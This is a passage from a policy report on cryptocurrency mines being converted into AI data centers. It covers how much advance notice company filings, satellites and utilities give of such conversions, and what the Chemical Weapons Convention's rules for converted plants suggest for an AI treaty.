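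Cipher, then called Cipher Mining, started mining at Black Pearl in June 2025, according to Baxtel's *Cipher Digital*. On November 3, less than five months later, the company announced that Amazon Web Services had leased 300 MW for 15 years, at a total rent of about $5.5 billion.

The location was less clear. In AllMind's transcript of that day's investor call, *CIFR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, an analyst tried to work out how Cipher could find 300 MW, starting from the capacity available at Stingray and Barber Lake. Cipher's chief executive, Tyler Page, answered that the company was "recutting an existing air-cooled 150 megawatts" but did not name the site. A careful listener could have identified it as Black Pearl, because Page had earlier described Black Pearl as a 300 MW site with its first 150 MW in use for mining. *Cipher Mining adds Amazon Web Services as data center client* (Foxley, 2025)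 named the right company and tenant but mistakenly placed the lease at Barber Lake.

The size was easier to estimate. Page said that if the whole site used air cooling, it would need 1.4 to 1.45 times as much power in total as its computers used. That implies 207 to 214 MW for the computers, close to the 216 MW in the later documents.

The bond offering in February 2026 confirmed the site's identity. Cipher Digital's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) identifies the borrower as a subsidiary called Black Pearl Compute. Cipher has said only that delivery began "at the beginning of August", so the table counts the days from each disclosure to August 1.

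| Date | Disclosure | What outsiders could learn | Days before first delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2025 | Quarterly update | Tenant, gross power, first delivery planned for July 2026 | 271 |
| February 3, 2026 | Report on the bond offering | Site, followed by detailed terms and a later schedule | 179 |
| February 24, 2026 | Annual results | Sale of some mining machines, construction under way | 158 |
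| August 4, 2026 | Quarterly results | Changed schedule, first capacity delivered | None |

Mining ended in February, so an observer who waited for the machines to stop would have had five to six months' notice instead of nine. Work or equipment orders had probably started even earlier, since Parameter reports that $232.5 million of the bond proceeds was to repay Cipher for money it had already put into the project.

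Cipher Digital's *Form 8-K* (2026) of August 4 describes the first delivery as two months ahead of the original schedule. That is correct if the original schedule is the one in the February bond documents, which had rent starting on October 1. But delivery was about a month later than the company had announced in November, although rent still started in August, as first planned.

The earlier schedule is more worrying for advance notice than a delay would be. Amazon asked for the first capacity sooner, and Cipher agreed to amend the lease. Cipher disclosed the amendment on August 4, after delivery had begun. An inspector who had planned a visit around the October date would have arrived two months after Amazon got its first space.

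Cipher Mining had reported an earlier amendment, to the Barber Lake lease, under Item 1.01. That report covers a revised agreement with Fluidstack and Google dated November 20, 2025. Cipher may have decided that moving a date by two months at Black Pearl did not need a separate report. Getting rent two months early is minor good news for an investor, but those two months could be most of the time a treaty body has for an inspection.

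The tenant would also switch on its AI chips somewhat later than delivery. Blockspace describes the lease as starting in phases as each hall becomes "rack-ready", meaning the tenant can bring in its computers. Installing them could add some weeks, though xAI needed only 19 days at Colossus from the first rack to the start of training.

### How other projects compare

Black Pearl's nine months seem fairly typical for the first part of a large project. For comparison, the table includes Barber Lake, which is new construction rather than a converted mine.

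| Project | AI contract | First delivery | Notice | Compared with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale, 25 MW for AMD | Early 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Six months at most | – |
| Black Pearl, for Amazon | November 2025 | August 2026 | Nine months | One month later than first announced |
| Childress, Horizon 1, for Microsoft | Late 2025 | August 2026 | About nine months | At least seven months later than IREN first hoped |
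| Barber Lake, for Fluidstack | September 2025 | Planned for late 2026 | More than a year | Later than the original September 30 deadline |

At Childress, IREN started building Horizon 1 in June 2025, months before it signed the Microsoft contract, and had already published plans for the building. Someone watching only for new AI contracts would have missed the start of construction. But Microsoft accepted only the first 50 MW in August 2026, so the notice for the remaining three buildings was longer.

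Barber Lake has the opposite problem, because the tenant moved in before the official delivery. On August 4, 314 days after the lease, Cipher said that Fluidstack was already occupying part of the building and installing network racks. Yet according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cipher Digital Q3 2026* (2026), Cipher did not plan to deliver the first data halls until the fourth quarter. A tenant can therefore install equipment months before the date that investors are watching, although network racks aren't AI chips.

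Core Scientific's work for CoreWeave shows that the later parts of a large contract can come with much longer notice. The companies had signed the leases by early 2025, so outsiders knew about some of the capacity nearly two years before it earned rent. Measuring to the start of billing overstates the notice, however, because Core Scientific had switched on much of the power months before it began charging for it.

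In each of these cases, outsiders learned of the contract before the first delivery. But all four projects are large or well publicized, and the companies behind them wanted investors to notice. An AI lease can raise a miner's share price and help it borrow, so the company has a strong reason to announce the lease early. An operator trying to avoid a treaty would have reason to keep it quiet.

### What filings miss

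A private miner such as Genesis Digital Assets has no general duty to publish its contracts, and neither does a state fund that mines bitcoin. Selling a mine can also end public reporting on it. In early 2026, Cipher sold its 49 percent stakes in three 40 MW mines to Canaan, a maker of mining machines. Cipher then had no reason to keep reporting on those sites, so further disclosure depends on their new owners.

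Small deals can go unreported even when the owner is a listed company, because the legal test depends on the company's finances rather than on how much AI the site can run. Amazon's rent at Black Pearl works out at about $1.7 million a year for each MW of critical IT load. A 10 MW mine converted on the same terms would earn about $11 million a year, or 5 percent of Cipher's 2025 revenue. Cipher might reasonably judge such a lease too small for a current report, although the site could hold about 2,500 GPUs. For a much larger company, even a site the size of Black Pearl might not matter enough to investors to require a report.

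An owner that uses its own chips may have no hosting contract to report. Page said in November 2025 that Cipher was considering this for 56 MW of unused capacity at Barber Lake, but Cipher later leased the capacity to Fluidstack. At the usual ratios, 56 MW could run about 14,000 GPUs, which would cost about $1.1 billion at IREN's prices. A company of Cipher's size would probably have had to report the purchase or the loan to pay for it. A richer company could spend that much without announcing it separately, and an owner could also buy the chips in smaller batches.

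Companies can also leave out the tenant's name. Cipher named Amazon in 2025, but its August 2026 announcement about Black Pearl mentioned only an "investment-grade hyperscale tenant". Anyone who had followed the project knew who the tenant was. If a company used the same wording for a new site, outsiders would not be able to tell which of several large technology companies it meant.

### Announcements that don't lead to AI

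Company announcements also produce false alarms. In November 2025, Cipher had 544 MW of gross power under contract for AI and described another 3.2 GW as its future pipeline. A list based on the pipeline would have included almost six times as many megawatts as one based on contracts. Some of those projects moved ahead. The Energy Mag's *Cipher Digital Secures 900 MW Texas Site Option and Accelerates Black Pearl* reports that Amazon has since leased Stingray, which Cipher is building with 70 MW of critical IT load. Others were still waiting for grid approval when Cipher described them.

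Apollo, the 900 MW site in The Energy Mag's title, is even less certain. Cipher has an option to buy the land and has asked the Texas grid operator to study the connection, but it has not named a tenant or given a construction schedule. A treaty body would be wrong to count Apollo as a data center at this stage.

Headline capacity figures can also combine AI and mining. BitcoinMiningStock's *Cipher Digital Inc. Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call* gives the company's operating and contracted capacity as 907 MW. Cipher's AI leases then came to 700 MW, including a new 100 MW lease. The other 207 MW matches the power Cipher had reported for its Odessa mine, so more than a fifth of the total was probably still used for bitcoin mining.

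False alarms are less serious than missed sites if a treaty body only has to ask the owner a question. They become a bigger problem if every announcement leads to an inspection. Signed contracts are a better starting point than project pipelines, though a contract can still fail. Blockport describes two leases, with Amazon and Microsoft, and notes that one may allow termination if the developer misses delivery milestones.

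### Filings by tenants, lenders and other companies

One reply to these objections is that other companies involved in a conversion may report it even if the operator doesn't. A tenant may disclose the lease, a lender may publish the terms of the loan, and an equipment supplier may announce a large order. There is good evidence that these documents add detail. The bond offering at Black Pearl made the site and delivery dates much clearer than Cipher's first announcement had, and Google's guarantee at Barber Lake revealed that a large company was backing a smaller tenant.

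Contracts with mining partners can provide evidence of a conversion before there is an AI tenant. In late November 2026, Hut 8 gave American Bitcoin 45 days to leave 200 MW of its sites, so the space should be empty by about mid-January 2027. Both companies were listed, so both had to consider what to report. Soluna's agreement with its investment partner, Spring Lane Capital, is another early sign. Basis Desk reports that Soluna will pay $10 million and offer stakes in the new projects to be able to move power from two mines to AI buildings without Spring Lane's consent. The announcement names the mines and gives the planned gross power of two of the AI projects, about 75 MW and 166 MW.

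Most of these examples, however, still involve a listed operator. Black Pearl's bonds, for instance, were sold privately. Cahill (2026), a law firm that worked on the sale, describes it as a Rule 144A offering, which lets companies sell bonds to large institutions without registering them with the SEC. The public learned the details largely because Cipher is listed and reported the sale. A private miner could borrow the same $2 billion and show the documents only to potential investors. Journalists might obtain a copy, but a treaty could hardly depend on their doing so.

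Large tenants' filings don't reliably reveal conversions either. Amazon's rent at Black Pearl averages about $370 million a year, enough to transform Cipher but small for Amazon. Chip suppliers usually report sales in broad categories rather than by customer site. A state-owned mine that paid for its own conversion and ran its own chips would have no tenant or outside lender to disclose it.

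## Can a conversion be seen from outside?

An observer already watching a mine would probably notice most large conversions before they were finished. New halls are visible from space about a year before they open, and new chillers and generators can be visible many months ahead. But an air-cooled refit inside an existing building could escape notice. Outsiders also can't count the chips or tell what they are running.

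### Why a mine is a hard starting point

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. A large bitcoin mine already has a substation and plenty of fans. It usually lacks backup generators, according to CIGRE US National Committee (2025), a group of power engineers.

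Heat doesn't distinguish mining from AI either. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so 100 MW of mining machines give off about as much as 100 MW of AI equipment. In December 2025, SatVu (2025), a British thermal-imaging company, published a satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, with heat visible at the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu did not name the mine, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot's mine is in Rockdale. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the satellite HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed, and ESA's *About HotSat-1* says the satellite stopped operating in December 2023. If the mine is Riot's, it had the heat pattern of a busy data center about two years before its first AI tenant signed a lease.

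Electricity records have the same problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) considers searching utility data for large loads that stay flat day and night, but such a search would also find smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. The paper cites a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, the largest up to 500 MW.

### The signs that change

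The timings below come mostly from the conversions described earlier, so they are examples rather than averages.

| Sign | Who could notice | When | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New halls | Satellite operators, neighbors, permit offices | 12 to 14 months before handover | A data center for other work |
| Chillers and backup generators | Satellite operators, air-permit offices | About 10 months before handover at Helios | A data center for other work |
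| Fall in mining output | The owner's business partners, sometimes investors | 5 to 6 months before delivery at Black Pearl | Low bitcoin price, hot weather |
| Fall in power use during the works | Utility | When the mining machines stop | Low bitcoin price, hot weather |
| Fiber works | Network companies, neighbors | During the works | Other customers nearby |
| Delivery of AI chips | Suppliers, shippers, perhaps neighbors | 19 days before training at Colossus | Other computer equipment |
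| Load no longer drops when power prices rise | Utility, grid operator | After the AI chips are running | A fixed-price power contract |

Backup generators are probably the best single sign of a conversion, because they are rare at mines and diesel engines normally need an air permit. Epoch AI uses these permits to learn how many generators a developer plans and how large they are. Companies often size the generators to cover the whole site, although Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup than that. The permit may also come late. TeraWulf had not applied for its generator permit at Hawesville six months after buying the site.

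The new cooling equipment for a liquid-cooled conversion is easy to see, but an air-cooled refit may need little new equipment outside the building. Epoch AI points out that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious outdoor fans yet can house tens of thousands of AI chips. IREN's 60 MW air-cooled refit at Childress could be similarly hard to recognize from above.

Fiber installation and deliveries are weaker signs. A neighbor may see trucks arrive but can't tell a rack of GPUs from other equipment. A large workforce is easier to spot, and people in a small town would surely notice the 1,200 or more contractors that TeraWulf needs at Lake Mariner each day. But this only helps a treaty body if somebody reports it.

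### How well satellite and permit tracking works

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that uses mostly public sources, estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. It usually learns that a site exists from company announcements, news stories, social media or other databases, and then buys images of it. It sometimes discovers unknown sites while examining a known one, but it acknowledges that it can miss obscure data centers, especially those below 100 MW. The 46 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of finding a conversion that nobody had mentioned.

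Once Epoch AI has found a site, it estimates the power of the computers from the type, number and size of the cooling units. Its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. At a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated an unrealistic 1.5 GW. Such mistakes might be more common at converted mines, because old mining fans can remain beside the new equipment.

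The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are better for following construction than for discovering data centers or monitoring finished ones. Free images, in which each pixel is ten meters across, are enough to show land clearing. Identifying generators and cooling towers takes a resolution of about 50 centimeters, and the small fans on chillers usually require better than 30 centimeters. The report also warns that smaller data centers in existing buildings may lack the distinctive features of a large campus, and converted sites present the same difficulty.

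Images are most useful for checking what companies say. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. In Memphis, photographs from a commissioned flight in early 2025 revealed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center. A satellite image from that October showed 12, fewer than the 15 that xAI's permit allowed.

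Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis, in which a classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. But the classifier only had to recognize data centers, not distinguish AI data centers from mines. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether analysts can tell converted mines from working ones.

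A list of mines would make conversions much easier to spot, because analysts could compare each site with earlier images of it instead of searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $1,000 each, monthly images of all 137 American mining sites would cost about $1.6 million a year, less than the cost of converting a quarter of a megawatt at Helios. Commercial firms already work on a larger scale, and SynMax's *How accurate is our data center forecasting* advertises weekly images of 886 data center campuses.

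Thermal images could add evidence about dormant sites, since a closed mine that warms up has come back into use. The heat could come from new mining machines, though, rather than a data center. SatVu, which sells thermal images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can reveal a data center starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. Even if that is true, detection at that stage would be too late for most of the purposes of advance notice.

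### What a utility could notice

Utilities are good at finding electricity use where there should be none. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes how a public utility in Chelan County, Washington, found unauthorized home crypto mines in 2018 by looking for sustained jumps in consumption. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering its local lines with the power its customers' meters recorded, which helped it cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall calculates that even 16 H100s draw about 26 kW with cooling, about as much as 20 average American households, and that a utility could usually spot them if they had their own meter.

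A mine that switches to AI is a different case, because the utility already expects it to use a lot of power. Parshall also finds that utilities can't directly detect AI chips behind the meter of a much larger customer, and a mine that converts one building at a time would be such a customer. Parshall leaves bitcoin mines out of the count of large industrial sites that could hide a cluster, assuming that a treaty would already require states to declare them. A rule that covered only the construction of AI data centers wouldn't require that.

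The utility might still notice a change in how the site uses power. According to CIGRE US National Committee, miners typically cut their use when power is expensive and otherwise run steadily. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes AI training as a fairly constant industrial load from hour to hour, although its power can drop sharply within seconds. A utility would therefore have good reason to question a former mine that kept running through several price spikes.

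This sign appears only after the AI chips are running, and perhaps months later if prices stay low. Some AI data centers also agree to use less power in a shortage, as xAI did in Memphis, which can make them look more like mines. Consumption would fall earlier, while workers replace the machines, but miners also shut down for ordinary business reasons.

Another government would have trouble using any of this evidence. Satellites can photograph a site without permission, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation.

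### Mining output as a signal

An observer usually can't tell from bitcoin's public ledger that a particular mine has stopped, because most miners join pools, which combine the work of many mines and share the rewards. A new batch of transactions, called a block, may identify the pool but not the site.

A single mine is also too small to stand out in the network's total. At American Bitcoin's efficiency, a 100 MW mine makes about 7.5 exahashes per second, or 0.8 percent of the network's estimated total in August 2026. The network adds about 1,000 blocks a week, and chance alone typically moves the weekly count by about 3 percent. If the whole mine shut down, this variation would hide the drop, as would larger changes such as the network's 17 percent fall since October 2025.

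Mining output is much more useful as evidence if the owner cooperates. Baker and colleagues note that anyone can check the results of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near certainty, without repeating the work. A checker could therefore ask a mine that reported 100 MW of mining for matching results. If the mine produced half of what its machines should make with that much power, the rest of the electricity must be going elsewhere, or the machines must be idle or less efficient than the owner claimed. The checker would also need to know that the results came from that site.

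### Research on finding undeclared sites

Baker and colleagues count satellite images, public information and inspections of suspected sites among 15 supplementary verification methods. They consider these methods too limited or too easy to get around to rely on alone. But avoiding one method can increase the risk of being caught by another, because hiding a data center tends to involve more contractors and staff, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues have more confidence in whistleblower programs and in tracking chips from the factory.

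Scher and Thiergart are similarly doubtful about remote detection. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes use, which they consider too little to reveal a secret data center. They also expect a state could hide the differences in cooling between AI and other data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is actively hiding its sites, outsiders can't rule out facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

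All three papers deal mainly with violators who want to stay hidden. Most mine conversions so far have been public business projects, and an owner with no duty to report has little reason to disguise the work. The papers' conclusions are probably too pessimistic for these projects, but they are more relevant to state-linked mines, whose owners may have reasons for secrecy.

### Chips and workloads

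Even when a conversion is well observed, its computing power remains very uncertain. If Epoch AI's method gave 100 MW for the computers at a site, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. The lower figure would mean chips equivalent to about 85,000 H100s at Epoch AI's ratio for Helios. The higher figure would mean more than 300,000 with chips like those Epoch AI expects in the fourth building at Lake Mariner. If the tenant had installed only some of its racks, the real number could be lower than either.

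A power meter at the site might show what the chips are doing, which outside images can't. During training, thousands of chips calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, repeating the cycle about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and developed a method to find it. When the operator didn't try to hide it, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Operators could hide some training, but in small-scale experiments the most effective disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result.

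Kimpson and colleagues did not test the method at a real data center, and they compared training with running finished models, not with mining. Other equipment with a similar rhythm could also cause a false detection. The meter has to take at least two readings a second. It also has to be outside the operator's control, so the owner or the state would have to let someone install it. Existing utility records are too infrequent to use instead. According to Parshall, about 85 percent of American commercial meters are smart meters that record every 15 minutes or every hour, which is at least 1,800 times too slow.

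## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention treat converted plants?

Installing a power meter or counting chips requires a right to enter the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, gives inspectors that right at former weapons plants, including plants that had switched to civilian work before then. A state that wanted to keep such a plant had to ask the other members for permission, destroy the specialized equipment and accept ten years of inspections. States converted 23 of the 97 plants they declared and destroyed the other 74.

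These plants were moving out of a prohibited use, whereas a cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI data center would be moving into a regulated one. The Convention's rules for ordinary chemical plants, some of which could switch to making weapons, may therefore be a closer comparison.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty. Its Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors. All 193 member states normally meet once a year in its Conference, and a smaller group of them, the Executive Council, meets several times a year. The treaty has about 200 pages of verification procedures, while the treaty on biological weapons has no formal system of checks (EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, 2018).

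### One rule for building and refitting

Article V, paragraph 5 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, as published by the OPCW, bars members from building new chemical weapons plants and from modifying existing facilities to produce such weapons. If it had mentioned only new plants, a state could have refitted a pesticide factory to make nerve gas without violating that paragraph. An advance-notice rule that covered only new data centers would likewise miss converted sites.

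The definition of a weapons plant is also broad. It covers any equipment "designed, constructed or used" since January 1, 1946 for the last stage of making a warfare agent or for filling munitions, and any building that houses that equipment. Use alone is enough, so a factory built for fertilizer and later used to make mustard gas counts as a weapons plant. The definition exempts plants that can make less than one tonne a year, plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product making up no more than 3 percent of output, and one small facility per state for permitted work such as research.

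A state had to stop all activity at its weapons plants when it joined, except for closing them. It had 90 days to finish closing them, and original members had until April 2007 to destroy them. Closing a plant meant disconnecting the production equipment, sealing pipes so that nobody could add or remove chemicals, and cutting the road and rail links for heavy transport. Until the state destroyed the plant, inspectors could visit up to four times a year on 48 hours' notice.

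### Declaring plants that already had a new use

Each state had 30 days after joining to declare every weapons plant it had owned or hosted since 1946. Part V of the treaty's Verification Annex, OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, required the state to report whether it had already used or modified the plant for something other than weapons. If so, the state had to describe the modifications, give the date the new activity began and explain what the plant now did.

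A state therefore had to list a plant even if it had been making paint since 1970. For original members, the declaration covered 51 years. States also had to report any weapons production equipment they had sent or received since 1946. The drafters accepted that some old equipment records would be missing, so for the years before 1970 states could give whatever information they still had and explain the gaps.

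The declaration identified the plant by its address, its position within the complex and its building number. It also listed the owners and every company that had operated the plant since 1946. A plant that changed hands would therefore stay on the list under the same location.

A country could declare a plant to the OPCW without making it public. One country asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information, and it still appears in official reports only as "a State Party", although inspectors have visited a converted plant there. States that worry about publicly revealing where their AI sites are could ask for similar protection.

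### Asking permission to convert

Under the Convention, a converted facility is a former weapons plant that the member states have approved for permitted uses. Under Article V, a state could request approval only "in exceptional cases of compelling need", and a plant without approval had to be destroyed.

The table shows the main steps and time limits.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Request for a plant already in civilian use | Within 30 days of joining |
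| Request for any other plant | Within 30 days of deciding to convert, and within four years of joining |
| First inspection | Within 90 days of the request |
| Talks if another member objects | Up to 90 days |
| Decision by the Conference | As soon as possible |
| Facility agreement | Within 90 days of approval, and before work starts |
| Detailed plans | At least 180 days before work starts |
| Agreed plan for the work and its verification | At least 60 days before work starts |
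| Annual reports and open access | For 10 years after certified completion |

In its request, the state had to justify keeping the plant, citing economic needs if the plant was not already in civilian use. It also had to describe the planned activity, the chemicals and yearly quantities involved, the buildings and equipment it wanted to keep, and what every other facility on the site did. It had to explain how the changes would prevent the plant from remaining on standby for weapons production.

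A plant already in civilian use could keep running while the members considered the request, but only if the state certified that it had disabled the specialized equipment and buildings and was not using them. This let harmless businesses continue without giving states a reason to start converting plants before asking for approval.

At the first inspection, inspectors checked the request against the plant. The OPCW's Director-General then sent recommendations to all members, and the Conference decided whether to approve the request, based on the Executive Council's advice. The treaty classes this decision as a matter of substance, so members try to reach consensus and, if they can't, need a two-thirds majority of those voting. A single state's objection could delay approval by up to 90 days but could not block it permanently.

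After approval, the state and the OPCW negotiated a facility agreement, which set the conditions for the conversion and the rules for inspecting it. They had to conclude this agreement before conversion work could begin. The detailed plans then listed what would happen to each item in the plant's inventory and when inspectors would be present. The plans were due 180 days before work began and the final version 60 days before, which gave the two sides about four months to settle differences.

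If they failed to agree on how to verify the work, it could still go ahead, but with inspectors on site and instruments monitoring it continuously. A state that stalled the talks would therefore get more inspection.

This is much earlier notice than the public gets of most AI conversions. Cipher announced its Black Pearl project nine months before the first delivery, but that period included construction, while the Convention's 180-day notice period ends when the work begins. The notice period is also longer than the 122 days xAI reported for its entire first project in Memphis.

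### What a converted plant could do afterward

The state had to destroy all specialized equipment and remove any features that distinguished the buildings from ordinary industrial ones. After that, the plant could not make, process or use any chemical on the treaty's Schedules 1 and 2, which list warfare agents and many of the ingredients for making them. It also could not make other highly toxic chemicals, or do work that needed special equipment for handling highly toxic or corrosive substances, unless the Executive Council decided there was no risk.

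For ten years after the Director-General certified the conversion, inspectors could enter at any time. They could inspect every area and piece of equipment and take samples anywhere in the facility to check for banned chemicals. They also had more limited access to the surrounding industrial site, where the operator could protect unrelated secrets. The state had to report on the plant's activities every year and, unless the Council decided otherwise, pay for the inspections.

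Article V sets the overall standard that a converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian facility that doesn't handle Schedule 1 chemicals. The drafters did not require conversion to be irreversible, presumably because they knew that an ordinary chemical factory might also be able to make weapons.

### Temporary conversion into destruction plants

States could also temporarily convert a weapons plant into one that destroyed chemical weapons. The plant already had equipment for handling dangerous chemicals, but that equipment also made it easier to resume weapons production, so the treaty sets a stricter standard for these conversions. The converted plant must be no more fit to resume weapons production than a closed plant under maintenance, and restarting production must take at least as long as it would at the closed plant.

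A state had to give 150 days' notice of the work. Inspectors had the right to visit within 90 days of the notice, and the two sides then had up to 60 days to conclude a "transition agreement" on seals, monitoring equipment and inspections. If both steps took the full time allowed, they would finish on day 150, just as the notice period ended. Even after that, the state could not remove or convert anything until there was an agreement, so delay hurt the state that wanted the conversion rather than the inspectors.

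A plant temporarily converted to destroy chemical weapons stayed on the list of weapons plants. Before the conversion began and after the destruction of weapons ended, it was subject to the same rules as other weapons plants, and original members had to destroy it by April 2007. States also had to declare any plants they had converted in this way before the treaty took effect, and those plants were inspected as weapons plants. An equivalent rule for AI would keep a site on the register when it went back to mining for a few months.

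### Novocheboksarsk and the yearly meeting

Russia asked to keep a plant at Novocheboksarsk, where the Soviet Union had produced a nerve agent. The Executive Council recommended approval on March 26, 1999, and the Conference agreed on June 29, according to OPCW's *Request from the Russian Federation for Conversion* (1999). The published decision, a single sentence, names the site's owner, the chemical company Khimprom, but omits what the plant would make and what conditions Russia had accepted. Other governments had the Director-General's report, so they knew much more than the public did.

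The 95 days between the two decisions depended mostly on when the Conference met. On the same day, it approved a plant in Volgograd only six days after the Council had recommended it, in a second decision titled *Request from the Russian Federation for Conversion* (1999). A plant in Chapaevsk that had filled munitions with mustard gas and lewisite waited much longer, from the Council's recommendation in December 1999 until the Conference's approval in May 2000, according to OPCW's *Request from the Russian Federation to Use the Chemical Weapons Production Facility* (2000).

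Waiting up to a year for a meeting was tolerable for a plant that had stopped making weapons long before, but the same wait could double the length of a commercial conversion like Helios, which took 13 months.

Some conversions also ran very late. The Convention gave original members until April 2003 to finish them, but one Russian plant was still being converted in 2012. The OPCW at least knew about the delay, because the plant was on its list and inspectors visited it twice that year.

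### A change for states that joined late

The deadline for conversions had a drafting problem. A state had up to four years after joining to request a conversion, but the work had to be finished within six years of the treaty taking effect in 1997. A state that joined after April 2003 could therefore request a conversion only after the deadline for finishing it had passed.

Libya joined in 2004 and wanted to keep former weapons plants for civilian production. In 2005 the members added paragraph 72bis to Part V of the Verification Annex. It requires the Executive Council to set a deadline for requests from late joiners and gives each of them up to six years after joining to complete the conversion. Apart from the dates, the procedure is unchanged. Libya's conversions must have relied on this paragraph, because the original deadline had passed before Libya joined.

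Iraq joined in 2009 and also asked to convert a plant. OPCW (2012) reports that at the end of 2011, nearly three years after Iraq's first declaration, there was still no deadline for destroying or converting its five plants. Conditions in the country made normal inspections difficult, and inspectors had first visited four of the plants by helicopter, without landing. In 2012, they inspected the plant that Iraq wanted to convert.

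An AI treaty would probably also gain members over time. If its deadlines all ran from the day the treaty began, it would need a similar amendment.

### How many plants states converted

OPCW (2025) reports that 14 states declared 97 weapons plants, of which 74 were destroyed and 23 converted. According to the United Nations, five states carried out the conversions, and all the declared plants had been destroyed or converted by the end of 2018.

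Conversion was more common than the phrase "exceptional cases" suggests. States had declared only 70 plants by the end of 2012, and they converted almost exactly a third of those. Syria, which joined in 2013, accounts for the other 27, and OPCW (2024) confirms that Syria destroyed all of them. The members may have applied the "compelling need" test generously, or states may have requested conversion only where they had a good case. Either way, many states will ask for an exception that saves them from demolishing a usable factory.

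These totals cover only the plants that states declared. Much can remain uncertain even after inspectors have verified every item on a list, as happened in Syria. The OPCW set up a team in 2014 to resolve problems with Syria's first declaration, and the team was still working on them ten years later. Libya declared chemical weapons in 2011 and 2012 that it had previously left out. Members can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, declared or not, but none did in 2011 or 2024.

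### After the ten years

The treaty leaves the Executive Council to decide what happens to inspections after ten years, rather than ending them automatically. OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2012) traces the discussion to an April 2009 proposal from the Secretariat. The Council approved a decision almost three years later, in February 2012, but the report does not give its terms.

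Inspections probably paused in the meantime. In its report on 2012, the OPCW says that all converted plants remained under systematic verification, but also that the Secretariat "resumed" checks in May at plants past the ten-year mark. By the end of the year, inspectors had visited five such plants in Russia and one in the unnamed state.

Inspections have continued at some plants for more than ten years after conversion. In 2024 the OPCW inspected two converted plants in Libya. At the end of 2011, the only plants without a certificate of destruction or conversion were in Iraq and Russia, so the Libyan plants must have been certified at least 12 years before the 2024 inspections. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, reports that only seven of the 23 converted plants are still under OPCW monitoring.

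Ten years was a reasonable time for a first review, but the members should have agreed on the next stage before the first period ended. An AI treaty with fixed monitoring periods could have the same problem much sooner, because AI chips and how companies use them change faster than chemical plants do.

### A conversion in the opposite direction

The obvious objection to using these rules as a model is that the plants were moving away from the activity the treaty controlled. Destroying specialized equipment, banning certain chemicals and taking samples all helped inspectors confirm that something dangerous was gone. When a bitcoin mine becomes an AI data center, the equipment that matters to an AI treaty is arriving, and the old mining machines are irrelevant. The closest AI equivalent of a converted weapons plant would be an AI data center that removed its chips and became a warehouse.

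The direction of conversion also affects who has a reason to report. A state had to destroy its plant unless it requested conversion, so telling the OPCW about its plans gave it a chance to keep the plant. A mine owner who is already allowed to run the site gains nothing from giving notice, and may lose time or a customer. An AI treaty would have to create an incentive to report, perhaps by making it illegal to switch on the chips until the owner has given notice.

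The burdens would also be harder to justify for AI data centers. States accepted inspections at any time because they had already agreed that weapons plants should not exist. An owner who converts a cryptocurrency mine hasn't done anything comparable, and most AI data centers would presumably be legal under a treaty that regulated AI rather than banning it. Requiring a vote by 193 governments for each conversion would be disproportionate.

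Finally, the Convention dealt with a limited number of old plants, and nobody could legally build more, so the work would eventually end. But owners can keep converting cryptocurrency mines as long as it is profitable, and there are many more candidates. The US government counted 137 mining sites in the United States alone, compared with 97 declared weapons plants worldwide.

The objection is convincing for the approval process and the later restrictions, but less so for some other parts of the treaty, which don't depend on the site having been a weapons plant. A ban or a duty to report can cover both construction and modification, whichever way a site is changing. A list can identify sites by building and include their past uses. Inspectors can also arrange access before work begins.

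However, the Convention prohibits converting a plant to weapons production (Article V, paragraph 5), so it offers no notice procedure to copy for that change. Article VI covers facilities that do legal work but could be misused.

### Ordinary chemical plants

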